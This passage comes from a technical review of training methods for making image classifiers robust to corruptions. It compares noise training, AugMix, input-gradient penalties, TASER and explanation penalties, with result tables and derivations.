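For a DenseNet on CIFAR-100, this mixture cut the average error on corrupted images from 51.3% to 39.3% but raised the clean error from 23.2% to 26.0%. No single norm brought the corrupted error below 43%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has small images in 200 classes, the gain averaged only 2.8 points across three architectures. Siedel and colleagues suggest repeating the runs to allow for chance, and the smaller differences between their mixtures are hard to interpret without that.

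### Interleaved noise

The methods described so far mix clean and altered pictures throughout training. Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026), in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, instead alternate between them, with one epoch of noisy pictures after every five epochs of clean ones. The noise is either Gaussian or impulse noise, which turns random pixel values black or white. Noisy pictures can produce very large updates, so the method rescales each noisy update to 0.4 times the typical update size in the last clean epoch, which adds almost no computation.

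The table gives errors in per cent, averaged over five seeds. The standard errors are at most 0.4 points.

| Network and training | Clean | Corrupted | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100: ordinary | 25.7 | 52.6 | |
| with Gaussian noise | 24.9 | 47.5 | |
| AugMix | 25.2 | 36.9 | |
| AugMix with Gaussian noise | 24.9 | 35.3 | |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet: ordinary | 25.8 | 89.1 | 63.2 |
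| with impulse noise | 25.1 | 87.3 | 61.8 |
| AugMix with impulse noise | 23.3 | 82.0 | 54.7 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet: ordinary | 20.1 | 69.5 | 55.9 |
| with Gaussian noise | 19.5 | 66.1 | 53.8 |

Wiemann and colleagues' CIFAR-100 baseline agrees with other papers, but their 89.1% for an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C does not. Other papers find an average error of about 58% to 62%, or an mCE of about 77%. Wiemann and colleagues report a normal error on clean images but an error of 82.6% even at the mildest severity of corruption. They probably prepared or scored the corrupted images differently, so their ImageNet-C gains may not hold under the usual procedure.

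It is also unclear how much the alternation itself contributes. It was compared with training on only clean images, training on only noisy images, and training with noise that fades over time, but not with the half-clean batches that Rusak and colleagues used. AugMix alone improved robustness to corruption far more than interleaved noise did.

The limit on noisy updates works much like a regularisation strength. Raising it from 0.4 to 2.0 cut the corrupted error with Gaussian noise on CIFAR-100 from 47.5% to 43.5%, but increased the clean error from 24.9% to 26.9%.

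Wiemann and colleagues also explain why noise training acts like a penalty. For weak Gaussian noise, the average loss is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(x + \sigma\varepsilon)\big] \approx L(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)$$

where Tr(H) is the sum of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each pixel. Training on noisy pictures therefore favours networks whose loss curves less sharply around each picture. For impulse noise the approximation also contains the input gradient, which Wiemann and colleagues describe as a penalty on its size. That is a loose description, because the term can be negative, and training could then lower the loss by making the gradient larger. Still, noise training plausibly reduces sensitivity to the pixels, just as the rival hypothesis proposes for explanation penalties, and it uses no explanations. This makes it an especially useful comparison.

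### Losses that aim at shape

Ranabhat, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs*, tried to shift a ResNet-18 from texture towards shape by changing the loss. One version blurs each picture by removing its high frequencies, giving x′, and penalises the difference between the outputs a of the first three convolutional layers:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + 0.2\,\|a(x) - a(x')\|^2$$

with the squared difference averaged over the outputs. The other version adds a contrastive loss, which pulls together the features of pictures from the same class and pushes apart those from different classes. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10-C in per cent.

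| Training | Clean | Corrupted | Noise types | Blur types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.8 | 68.3 | 51.5 | 70.9 |
| Low-frequency consistency | 84.2 | 68.6 | 49.6 | 72.8 |
| Contrastive loss | 86.2 | 69.1 | 51.1 | 71.7 |

Gains of 0.3 and 0.8 points without error bars could easily be due to chance. The contrastive loss also raised clean accuracy more than corrupted accuracy, so it may simply have produced a slightly better classifier. The consistency loss improved accuracy under blur, as expected from training against blurred copies, but reduced it under noise.

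A standard ResNet-18 can also lower the consistency loss simply by shrinking its convolutional filters. Its predictions stay nearly the same because a normalisation step rescales the output of each convolutional layer.

Ranabhat and colleagues left direct measurements of shape and texture bias to later work. Their baseline is also weak, since Modas and colleagues reached 95.0% clean accuracy with a ResNet-18, and AugMix raised that model's accuracy on corrupted images by 14.6 points. Beating these losses would prove little, though they are of interest because they are related to explanation penalties.

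### Larger pretraining

Someone who needs a robust classifier can often download a larger one. Mintun and colleagues tested a ResNeXt-101 pretrained on a large collection of loosely labelled images. Its error was 38.1% on ImageNet-C and 39.2% on ImageNet-C̄, the set of unfamiliar corruptions, compared with about 58% on both for an ordinary ResNet-50. A ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had a similar error on ImageNet-C (41.0%) but a much higher one on ImageNet-C̄ (48.3%). Pretraining seems to have helped with a wider range of corruptions, although the ResNeXt-101 is also a much bigger network.

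The 2025 results of Zimmerli and colleagues separate the effect of training data from that of model size more cleanly, because two of their CLIP models share an architecture and a data selection method. Averaged over the five corruption severities, training on six times as much data improved robustness by only four points. Noise training improved a ResNet-50 by more than that, though the two measures are not quite the same.

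Pretrained networks can still gain from training on corrupted pictures. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer on 10,000 blurred pictures, and its accuracy on new blurred pictures rose from 64.9% to 75.3%. They call this adversarial training, but the blur does not depend on the network. Accuracy on noisy pictures hardly changed, and fine-tuning on noise had equally little effect on accuracy for blurred pictures. However, the test set of 1,000 pictures was too small to reliably detect a change of one or two percentage points.

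### When the training pictures resemble the test

Researchers usually keep the exact test corruptions out of training. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, removed contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness changes from AugMix. But they kept an operation that reduces the number of brightness levels, which looks rather like JPEG compression, one of the test corruptions.

PRIME adds no noise to images, yet its colour transformation alone raised accuracy under noise from 27.3% to 67.4% on the ImageNet subset. Modas and colleagues found that blending a recoloured image with the original produces speckles much like those of the noise corruptions.

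A network may need very few training images that resemble a corruption to become robust to it. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur and gradually reduced the share of impulse noise. Error on impulse noise stayed low until that share was almost zero.

A simple check is to leave the most similar corruption family out of the average for both the method and its baseline. The next table leaves out the noise types and gives the gains in percentage points.

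| Comparison | All corruptions | Without noise types |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise against ordinary training, ImageNet-C | 10.2 | 4.8 |
| AugMix against ordinary training, ImageNet-C | 9.1 | 8.1 |
| Interleaved Gaussian noise against ordinary training, CIFAR-100-C | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| p-norm mixture against ordinary training, both CIFAR sets | 13.0 | 4.8 |
| p-norm mixture added to AugMix, CIFAR-100-C | 3.4 | −0.1 |
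| PRIME against AugMix, CIFAR-10-C | 1.2 | 0.3 |

Adding p-norm noise to AugMix appears to help in the first column but not in the second. On ImageNet-C, plain noise training beats AugMix overall but does 3.3 points worse when the noise corruptions are excluded.

Which corruption family to leave out depends on the method. AugMix overlays shifted copies of an image, which resembles blur, yet leaving out the blur types only lowers its gain on CIFAR-10-C from 14.7 points to 14.0. The official families also don't always group corruptions that behave alike. Mintun and colleagues found that frosted-glass blur behaves more like noise for some augmentations, because it shuffles neighbouring pixels.

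A smaller gain when noise is left out does not prove that the rest of the gain came from resemblance between the training and test corruptions, since an ordinary network also has the most room to improve on noise. The C̄ sets provide a second check. For a ResNet-50, AugMix's gain fell from 8.9 points on ImageNet-C to 5.3 on ImageNet-C̄, and the gain from learned noise fell from 9.3 to 3.8. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) excludes the test sets' noise types from its training noise and also tests on the C̄ sets.

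A report on an explanation penalty should give the average over all corruptions, the result on a C̄ set, and the average without the corruption family most similar to the alterations used in training. Those alterations include any used only to compare explanation maps. Choosing which family to leave out before seeing the results removes the temptation to pick the one whose exclusion makes the penalty look best.

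### Which baseline to use

With limited resources, Gaussian noise on half of each batch is the natural choice because it takes only a few lines of code, though finding a good σ means trying several values. PRIME is also practical if the augmented images are generated in advance. With one stored copy per training image and no extra training steps, a ResNet-18 reached 65% accuracy on the corrupted ImageNet subset, compared with 49.7% for standard training and 68.8% for PRIME with new copies generated throughout training.

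With a pretrained model, every method should start from the same weights and train for the same number of steps. One run should fine-tune on clean images only, because further training can change accuracy by itself. Noise training and PRIME both work in this setting, and their ResNet-50 results above come from fine-tuning. If the likely corruption is known, as with a camera that often loses focus, the baseline should train on that corruption.

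When the corruptions a classifier will face are unknown, AugMix or PRIME is the better baseline, because broad augmentation is more likely to include something similar to them. Mintun and colleagues found that the harm from adding many unrelated augmentations was much smaller than the benefit from adding a few relevant ones.

If unlabelled pictures from the new setting become available later, another option is to update the averages and variances in the network's normalisation layers, which requires no retraining. Modas and colleagues did this with 400 corrupted pictures, and an ordinary ResNet-18's accuracy on the corrupted ImageNet subset rose from 49.7% to 63.9%. A PRIME network's accuracy rose from 71.6% to 75.3% with only eight pictures. An explanation penalty tested without this step should be compared with baselines that also omit it.

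## Penalising the input gradient

Gradient-norm regularisation directly reduces a classifier's sensitivity to its input pixels, which noise training does only indirectly. It is the main control for an explanation penalty and is hard to outperform. Kozyra and Reinert (2026) report in *TASER* that a gradient penalty raised a small network's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 73.4% to 81.4%.

### Why a small gradient should help

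Write g for the input gradient of the loss and H for the matrix of its second derivatives. For a small change δ to the picture,

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta$$

Let δ be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each of n pixel values. If we ignore the last term for now, the change in the loss is g·δ, which has mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma\|g\|$, where $\|g\|$ is the length of the gradient. The noise has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. A change of that length raises the loss most when it points along g, and the increase is then $\sigma\sqrt{n}\,\|g\|$, which is $\sqrt{n}$ times the typical effect of the noise.

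A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. If σ is 0.1 and the gradient norm is 0.5, noise typically moves the loss up or down by 0.05, while the worst change of the same length raises it by about 2.8. If the network initially gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, a rise of 0.05 in the loss lowers that probability to 0.94, and a rise of 2.8 lowers it to 0.06.

Halving the gradient norm would halve both effects, reducing the loss by 1.4 under the attack but by only 0.025 under the noise. A gradient penalty can therefore greatly improve a network's results under attack while barely changing them under mild noise.

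A small gradient is also not enough by itself. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, consider the lead m(x) of the correct class over the best wrong one. No change of length up to ε can alter the prediction if

$$\frac{m(x) - \omega(\varepsilon)}{\|\nabla m(x)\|} \ge \varepsilon$$

where ω(ε) is the largest error that the first-order approximation makes over changes of that length. Dividing every class score by ten makes the gradient ten times smaller, but it shrinks the lead equally and leaves every prediction as it was. Cross-entropy works against this trick because it rewards a large lead. With too strong a penalty, though, the network can no longer separate the classes. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) makes the same point formally, showing that performance suffers when training pushes all the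 derivatives of the class scores to zero.

### Noise training as a gradient penalty

Averaged over Gaussian noise, g·δ vanishes, and what remains is the curvature term $\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\mathrm{Tr}(H)$ from the earlier account of noise training. The gradient seems to have dropped out, but part of it is inside H. The loss depends on the pixels only through the class scores f. Let J, the Jacobian, be the table of derivatives of every class score with respect to every pixel. The chain rule then gives

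$$H = J^{\top} A\, J + \sum_c r_c \nabla^2 f_c$$

where A holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the scores, and $r_c$ is the predicted probability of class c, minus one if c is the correct class.

The part containing J measures squared sensitivity. For cross-entropy, its trace equals the average of $\|g\|^2$ over labels drawn from the network's predicted probabilities. If those probabilities are accurate, weak noise therefore acts like a penalty of $\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\|g\|^2$, plus the other part's contribution. At σ = 0.1, this gives λ = 0.005.

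The other part measures how sharply the class scores curve. It is small when the network fits its training labels well, because the $r_c$ are then close to zero. It also vanishes almost everywhere in networks built from ReLU units, such as a standard ResNet, because each score is then piecewise linear, so it has no curvature within each piece. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) derives a similar split for noise added to a network's internal representation, and uses GELU, a smooth unit, to keep the curvature part from vanishing.

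Finlay and Oberman credit the link between noise training and squared-gradient penalties to a 1995 paper by Christopher Bishop. They expect the two methods to produce networks with similar adversarial robustness. The link is less direct for impulse noise, which on average pulls every pixel towards mid-grey. Wiemann and colleagues derive a formula that weights each pixel's gradient by ½ − x, where x is the pixel's value, so black and white pixels count most and mid-grey pixels don't count at all.

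### Where the approximation breaks

As the noise gets stronger, the effect of the gradient grows in proportion to σ and that of the curvature in proportion to σ². If Tr(H) is 10 in the CIFAR-10 example, both effects are 0.05 at σ = 0.1. At σ = 0.2, the gradient contributes 0.1 and the curvature 0.2.

The loss of a real network can curve much more sharply than that. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) divides the greatest curvature of the loss by the length of its gradient. This ratio averaged about 10,000 for an ordinary vision transformer and about 2 for one trained with a gradient penalty, with large differences between pictures. In the worst direction, curvature affects the loss more than the gradient does once the change to the picture is longer than two divided by this ratio, which is 0.0002 for the ordinary network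 and about 0.9 for the other. Even the mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C makes a change of length about 31 to a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. The loss curves far less in most random directions than in the worst one, but the gradient at the clean picture is still a poor guide to the loss at that distance.

Some tests use even larger perturbations. *ConwayNet* (2026) adds noise with σ up to 1.2 on the 0-to-1 scale, which is more than the whole range from black to white. A local approximation is not useful for perturbations this large.

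Clipped noise raises a black pixel by 0.4σ on average, so the gradient term no longer averages to zero. Whether the loss rises or falls then depends on the sign of the gradient at dark and bright pixels.

The gradient of a ReLU network jumps wherever a unit switches on or off. Finlay and Oberman point out that the loss can rise steeply just beyond such a point, even if the gradient at the image is tiny.

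The first-order effect of corruptions such as fog and blur, which are not random directions in pixel space, depends on how closely the particular change aligns with the gradient. The effect could be anywhere between that of random noise and the worst case.

### How to compute the penalty

The standard method is double backpropagation. It first backpropagates through the network to find the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel, and computes the penalty from those derivatives. It then backpropagates through that whole calculation to find how each parameter affects the penalty. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured 1.85 seconds per batch for a large transformer trained this way, compared with 0.75 for ordinary training and 2.94 for adversarial training with a three-step attack.

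Finlay and Oberman avoid the second differentiation. They take a small step h along the unit vector d in the direction of the gradient, and measure how much the loss changes:

$$\|\nabla_x L(x)\|^2 \approx \left(\frac{L(x + hd) - L(x)}{h}\right)^2$$

The program treats d as fixed, so ordinary backpropagation is enough. This was about 50% faster than double backpropagation on CIFAR-10 networks. With h = 0.01, training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet took about 33 hours instead of 20. The approximation's error is useful because the penalty increases if the loss curves upwards between x and x + hd, so training also discourages curvature.

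Researchers also differ in which derivatives they penalise.

| Penalty | What it measures | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Loss gradient | Sensitivity of the loss to each pixel | Nearly zero for confident predictions, even when the scores are sensitive |
| Jacobian | Sensitivity of every class score to each pixel | An exact calculation needs a backward pass for each class |
| Layer spectra | The most that each layer's weights can stretch their input | Takes no account of the pictures |

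The layer penalty uses the largest singular value of each weight matrix, which is the greatest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. The product of these values is an upper bound on the sensitivity of a plain chain of layers with ReLU units, but it is usually far above the network's real sensitivity. Spectral normalisation is stricter because it rescales the weights to keep each value at or below a fixed limit.

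How to measure the gradient's length depends on the perturbation. The sum of squared derivatives suits Gaussian noise. If an attack can shift every pixel by up to ε, the largest first-order rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives (the L1 norm), so defences against such attacks usually penalise the L1 norm.

All these penalties treat every pixel alike, whereas Ross's explanation penalty sums only over marked pixels. Some other methods treat a smooth gradient map as a property of a good explanation.

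### Smooth units and adversarial attacks

Before 2024, gradient penalties had a poor record on ImageNet compared with adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues argued that ReLU units were largely to blame. They trained a Swin Transformer, a vision transformer with smooth GELU units, on the loss

$$0.8\,L + 1.2\,\frac{\varepsilon}{s}\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1$$

with ε = 4/255, the largest pixel change in their main test. The factor s = 0.225 converts ε to the standardised pixels that the network receives. The penalty is thus a first-order estimate of how much an attack could raise the loss, and computing it requires no attacked pictures.

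The table gives accuracies in per cent. The attack is AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, and the column headings give the largest allowed change to a pixel.

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8 | 72.0 | 66.2 | 51.6 |
| Adversarial | 77.2 | 72.5 | 67.4 | 56.1 |

Accuracy against the strongest of these attacks was 52% with the penalty and 56% with adversarial training, but the penalty took only 63% of the computing time. Increasing the penalty's weight from 1.2 to 1.4 raised accuracy under attack by almost a point and lowered accuracy on clean images by about a point and a half. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, the penalty gave 39.6% accuracy under attack and 77.7% on clean images, compared with 42.1% and 69.8% for adversarial training.

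To test the role of the units, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced the ReLUs in a pretrained ResNet-50 with GELUs or SiLUs, another smooth type. They briefly fine-tuned each version to recover its accuracy, then trained copies with either the penalty or adversarial training.

| Units | Penalty: clean | Penalty: under attack | Adversarial: clean | Adversarial: under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
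| ReLU | 16.9 | 6.8 | 59.5 | 31.6 |
| GELU | 60.3 | 30.0 | 59.3 | 32.6 |
| SiLU | 61.8 | 30.6 | 60.6 | 33.4 |

Using smooth units changed the result of adversarial training by about one point and that of the gradient penalty by 23 points. This is probably because training with the penalty requires the derivative of a gradient. A ReLU's slope is constant on either side of its corner, so this derivative misses how the gradient would change if a unit switched on or off.

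ReLU networks can still benefit from a gradient penalty. On CIFAR-10, Finlay and Oberman's penalty cut the error under attacks of up to 2/255 from 70.8% to 18.5%, but raised the clean error from 4.4% to 9.0%. Their smaller images may have helped, as may their use of finite differences, since a finite step can cross a corner in the network's function that an exact derivative misses.

When a strong gradient penalty is used as a control on a standard ResNet, it may do badly because the training fails. We then can't tell from the comparison whether lower sensitivity would have been enough. Explanation penalties computed from gradient maps can fail in the same way. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that training collapsed without an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each parameter, and a very low initial learning rate. A fair control therefore needs its own tuning and a check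 that its input gradients became smaller.

The penalised transformer and the adversarially trained one had nearly the same gradient norm and curvature at clean images. Both quantities rose faster in the penalised transformer along the path towards an attacked image. This fits the small-change approximation, since the penalty controls the loss only very close to each training image.

All these figures measure adversarial robustness, so they don't show how accurate the networks are on images with noise, blur or fog. A penalty strong enough to match adversarial training might also produce similarly mixed results on corrupted images.

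### Aligning gradients with edges

The gradient maps of robust networks have smaller values and also a different pattern. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared each map with the picture's edges, where brightness changes sharply. The correlation, computed on logarithms, was −0.45 for the ordinary transformer and +0.56 for both robust ones. The ordinary transformer was thus more sensitive in flat regions, while the robust ones were more sensitive at edges.

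They then asked whether this alignment could itself produce robustness. Instead of penalising the size of the gradient, they trained a network to increase the cosine similarity between the gradient of a class score and a map of edge strength:

$$\cos\big(\nabla_x f_t(x),\ |g_u * x|^2 + |g_v * x|^2\big)$$

Here $g_u$ and $g_v$ are filters that respond to horizontal and vertical changes in brightness, and $t$ is a class drawn at random, with more likely classes drawn more often. The network reached 35.0% accuracy under the 4/255 attack, compared with zero for ordinary training and 56.1% for adversarial training. Its clean accuracy was 76.8%.

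The result depended on the choice of map. When the map was the gradient of the loss rather than of a class score, the similarity never rose above zero. When it was the absolute value of the class-score gradient, training aligned the maps with the edges, but the network was not robust. Its gradient flipped sign rapidly from pixel to pixel, a pattern that taking absolute values hides. A network can therefore satisfy a constraint on its explanation map without becoming more robust.

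Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues take the successful version as evidence that image-like gradients directly cause robustness. The experiment shows that constraining the gradient's direction can greatly improve robustness, but it doesn't fully separate the effect of direction from that of size. Cosine similarity ignores the gradient's length, yet training for alignment may still shorten it, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues describe the resulting gradients as smooth. Training another network to match scrambled edge maps, much as Noack and colleagues scrambled their target maps, would help separate the two effects.

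### Results on corrupted pictures

Kozyra and Reinert provide more direct evidence on corruption. They trained a small residual network with smooth units on CIFAR-10, using three seeds for each method, and chose the strength of each penalty by clean validation accuracy. Their plain gradient penalty applies to the Jacobian. The table gives accuracies in per cent, with standard errors for the corrupted images in brackets.

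| Training | Clean | CIFAR-10-C | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.3 | 73.4 (0.1) | 15.9 |
| Layer spectra | 92.7 | 77.4 (0.1) | 15.4 |
| Gradient penalty | 92.0 | 81.4 (0.1) | 10.6 |
| TASER | 92.2 | 81.8 (0.3) | 10.4 |
| Gradient penalty and TASER | 91.7 | 82.9 (0.2) | 8.8 |

The gradient penalty raised corrupted accuracy by 8.0 points and clean accuracy by 2.7, so the gap between them shrank by 5.3 points, or a third. The penalty on layer spectra improved clean accuracy more but left the gap almost unchanged, which suggests that it mainly improved the classifier's general accuracy rather than its robustness. Any explanation penalty tested on this network would have to beat 81.4% before the gain could be attributed to the explanation.

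A clean accuracy of 89.3% is low for CIFAR-10, and the rise of about three points under every penalty suggests that the ordinary network was overfitting. A better-trained baseline might gain less. Kozyra and Reinert did not compare the penalties with noise training or AugMix. They also reported only the average over the fifteen corruptions, which could hide losses under fog and low contrast.

### What TASER penalises

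A plain gradient penalty discourages sensitivity in every direction, including those that turn a cat into a dog. TASER uses an estimate of which directions lead away from natural pictures. If p(x) is the probability density of the training pictures, then $s(x) = \nabla \log p(x)$ points in the direction in which a picture becomes more typical of them. Kozyra and Reinert estimate s with a second network trained to remove noise from pictures. For each picture they compute

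$$T(x) = \Delta f(x) + s(x)\cdot\nabla f(x)$$

where f is the probability of the predicted class and Δf is the sum of its second derivatives with respect to the pixels. The penalty is the variance of T within a batch.

The second term of T measures how much the prediction changes as the picture becomes more or less typical. Under some conditions on p and f, the average of T² equals

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla^2 f\|_F^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f^{\top}\,(-\nabla^2 \log p)\,\nabla f\big]$$

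which is a curvature penalty plus a gradient penalty that varies with direction. If the data followed a standard Gaussian distribution, every direction would count equally, and TASER would reduce to a plain gradient penalty with a curvature penalty added.

On CIFAR-10-C, TASER beats the plain gradient penalty by 0.4 points, which is about one standard error, so the two are indistinguishable. TASER also took 156 seconds per epoch, against 41 for the gradient penalty. The combined method leads by 1.5 points, which is harder to attribute to chance. But it applies both penalties at full strength, so a stronger gradient penalty alone might have done as well. Its clean accuracy is also slightly lower, as expected from stronger regularisation.

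TASER had a clearer advantage on MNIST-C, with 86.5% accuracy against 84.1% for the gradient penalty and 78.8% for ordinary training. Combining the two methods gave 84.5%, less than TASER alone. As a control on the same dataset, Kozyra and Reinert rotated s away from its estimated direction while keeping its length. When they rotated it 90 degrees, to a random perpendicular direction, accuracy was 82.6%, so about half of TASER's gain over ordinary training remained. The other half seems to depend on the estimate of what natural pictures look like, though this test used only one seed.

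The method's accuracy also depends on the noise level assumed for the second network. When this level was 0.10 instead of 0.03, accuracy on MNIST-C fell to 79.3%, barely better than ordinary training.

### TASER's failure with augmentation

Kozyra and Reinert also added TASER to TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises disagreement between the predictions for clean and attacked pictures. They varied only the augmentation. The table gives percentage accuracies on CIFAR-10 without and with TASER.

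| Augmentation | Clean, without | Clean, with | Attacked, without | Attacked, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2 | 65.9 | 22.0 | 29.4 |
| Flips | 72.3 | 65.4 | 28.7 | 30.0 |
| Flips and crops | 74.1 | 61.9 | 34.4 | 25.7 |

TASER improved accuracy under attack when training used no augmentation, but with the usual flips and crops it lowered accuracy under attack by 8.7 points and clean accuracy by 12.2 points. The best result in the table comes from augmentation without TASER.

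Kozyra and Reinert suggest that the cause is a mismatch between the altered pictures and the fixed network that estimates s. This is plausible for crops, which add artificial borders, but less convincing for flips. Flips alone reduce clean accuracy by 6.9 points, even though a mirrored photograph is about as natural as the original. Kozyra and Reinert acknowledge that the test does not isolate the cause.

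The CIFAR-10-C results do not have this problem. That training also used flips and crops, but it applied the task loss to the altered pictures and the penalties to the originals. It is an open question whether the same separation would solve the problem for TASER in adversarial training.

### Layer-wise derivative control

A penalty on the whole network's gradient could leave large sensitivities inside it, if one layer amplifies a change and a later one cancels it. Martnishn and Anderson (2026), in *Layer-Wise Derivative Controlled Networks*, therefore penalise the derivatives at every layer:

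$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{l} \big\|S^{(l)}\big\|_F^2, \qquad S^{(l)} = \frac{\partial h^{(l)}}{\partial x}$$

where $h^{(l)}$ is the output of layer l. The program updates S during the forward pass, multiplying it at each layer by the weights and by the slopes of the units, so it does not need double backpropagation.

In an experiment on CIFAR-10, the final layers of a residual network were replaced with a version that combines the input-gradient penalty with learned cubic units. Over three seeds, average accuracy on nineteen corruptions rose from 61.5% to 63.8%. Clean accuracy rose by only about 0.2 points, so nearly all of the gain came from a smaller drop in accuracy between clean and corrupted images. Accuracy improved most on noise, by 5.8 points for impulse noise and 5.0 for Gaussian noise. It also improved by 1.5 points on fog and 1.3 on low contrast, where Ford and colleagues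 found losses after noise training.

The comparison changes both the units and the penalty, so it cannot show which one helped. Its statistical test also overstates the evidence, because it treats 57 combinations of corruption and seed as independent although they come from only three pairs of trained networks.

Martnishn and Anderson compare their penalty with an ordinary input-gradient penalty on handwritten digits, but the input-gradient penalty appears to have been too weak. In the smallest ReLU network, the mean gradient size was 0.169 without it and 0.170 with it. Because the gradients barely changed, the comparison there is not evidence that controlling gradients at the input works worse than controlling them at every layer.

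Martnishn (2026), in *DREG*, tested a simpler layer-wise penalty without the cubic units. For each unit, it multiplies the squared slope by the squared size of the incoming weights, then sums the results within each layer and averages over layers. Across 960 runs with small networks, average accuracy on the noisy datasets was 75.2% with this penalty, 75.3% with spectral normalisation, 74.6% with an input-gradient penalty and 74.4% with no regularisation. None of those datasets contains corrupted images. The "noisy" version of the handwritten digits has wrong labels on 40% of its training images, and Martnishn left out CIFAR-10-C because it needed too much computing.

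## Training with explanations supplied from outside the model

A mask limits the gradient penalty to the pixels that a person or a program has marked as irrelevant. Masks can work well against misleading markers and backgrounds, but it is much less clear that they help against noise or blur.

### Right for the right reasons

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, pioneered this approach for neural networks. For picture n, the mask A is 1 at each pixel d that should be irrelevant and 0 elsewhere. Their loss is

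$$L = \sum_n -\log \hat{y}_{nc} + \lambda \sum_n \sum_d \Big(A_{nd}\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk}\Big)^2 + \lambda_2 \|\theta\|^2$$

where $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class k, c is the correct class, and the last term keeps the parameters small. The penalty shrinks gradients on irrelevant pixels and makes no demand on the relevant ones. Ross and colleagues chose this because even relevant pixels can have small gradients, and nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be.

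Their main image test was Decoy MNIST, in which each handwritten digit has a 4-by-4-pixel grey square in one corner. The shade of the square reveals the digit in the training set but is random in the test set. An ordinary small network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training pictures and 55% on the test pictures. With the squares masked, it reached about 96%, matching the same network on normal digits.

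One training step on one of these pictures, with invented but realistic numbers, goes as follows:

1. The network gives the correct digit a probability of 0.8, so the cross-entropy is 0.22.
2. The program adds up the log-probabilities of all ten digits and takes the derivative of the sum with respect to each of the 784 pixels.
3. It multiplies these derivatives by the mask, which leaves the 16 in the grey square. Suppose each is 0.01.
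4. Their squares add up to 0.0016. With λ = 1,000, the penalty is 1.6.
5. The program differentiates the total, 1.82, with respect to the parameters and updates them. This takes double backpropagation, because the penalty already contains a derivative.

Halving the 16 derivatives would cut the penalty to 0.4, which would lower the total loss as long as the cross-entropy rose by less than 1.2.

With two classes, scores $f_1$ and $f_2$, and a probability p for the first class, the derivative of the sum over classes in step 2 is $(1-2p)\,\nabla(f_1 - f_2)$. Unlike the gradient of the loss, this derivative does not approach zero when the network is confident and correct. But it is zero at p = ½, so there is no penalty on a picture when a two-class network is undecided about it, even if the score depends heavily on the marker.

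Choosing λ by validation accuracy is risky because the validation images usually contain the same misleading marker as the training images. Ross and colleagues therefore choose λ to balance the sizes of the two loss terms.

### Contextual decomposition

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, replaced the gradient with a different explanation. Their method, contextual decomposition explanation penalisation (CDEP), splits the class scores g(x) into two parts:

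$$g(x) = \beta(x) + \gamma(x)$$

Here β is the contribution of a chosen group of pixels and γ is everything else. The program carries both parts through the network layer by layer. The penalty is the absolute difference between the softmax of β and a target the user sets.

CDEP scores a group of pixels together, including their interactions, whereas Ross's penalty adds up the sensitivities of individual pixels. CDEP also requires less computation. The decomposition happens during the forward pass, so ordinary backpropagation is enough, and the early layers can be frozen so that only the last ones are trained.

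Rieger and colleagues tested it on photographs of skin lesions from the ISIC collection. About half of the benign lesions have a coloured patch beside them and none of the malignant ones do, so a network can learn to use the patch as a sign that a lesion is benign. The table gives results on test pictures without patches, averaged over three runs. AUC is the chance that the network rates a random malignant lesion as more likely to be malignant than a random benign one. F1 combines the share of cancers the network finds with the share of its cancer predictions that are correct.

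| Training | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary, leaving out pictures with patches | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Ross's gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 |

CDEP performed best, but discarding the images with patches achieved more than half of its gain. The gradient penalty's poor result is weak evidence against it, because memory limits forced Rieger and colleagues to use small batches and kept them from trying a wider range of settings.

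### Relevance maps in vision transformers

Chefer and colleagues used masks to briefly fine-tune already trained vision transformers. They used only 1,500 images, three from each of 500 ImageNet classes.

Their relevance map comes from the attention layers, in which each patch of the picture draws information from the others. For each layer, the program multiplies the attention weights by the gradient of the class score with respect to them, sets negative values to zero and averages the result over the layer's parallel attention heads. Calling that average $\bar{A}$, it updates a running map R with $R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}R$. With S as the object mask and $\bar{S}$ as the background mask, the loss is

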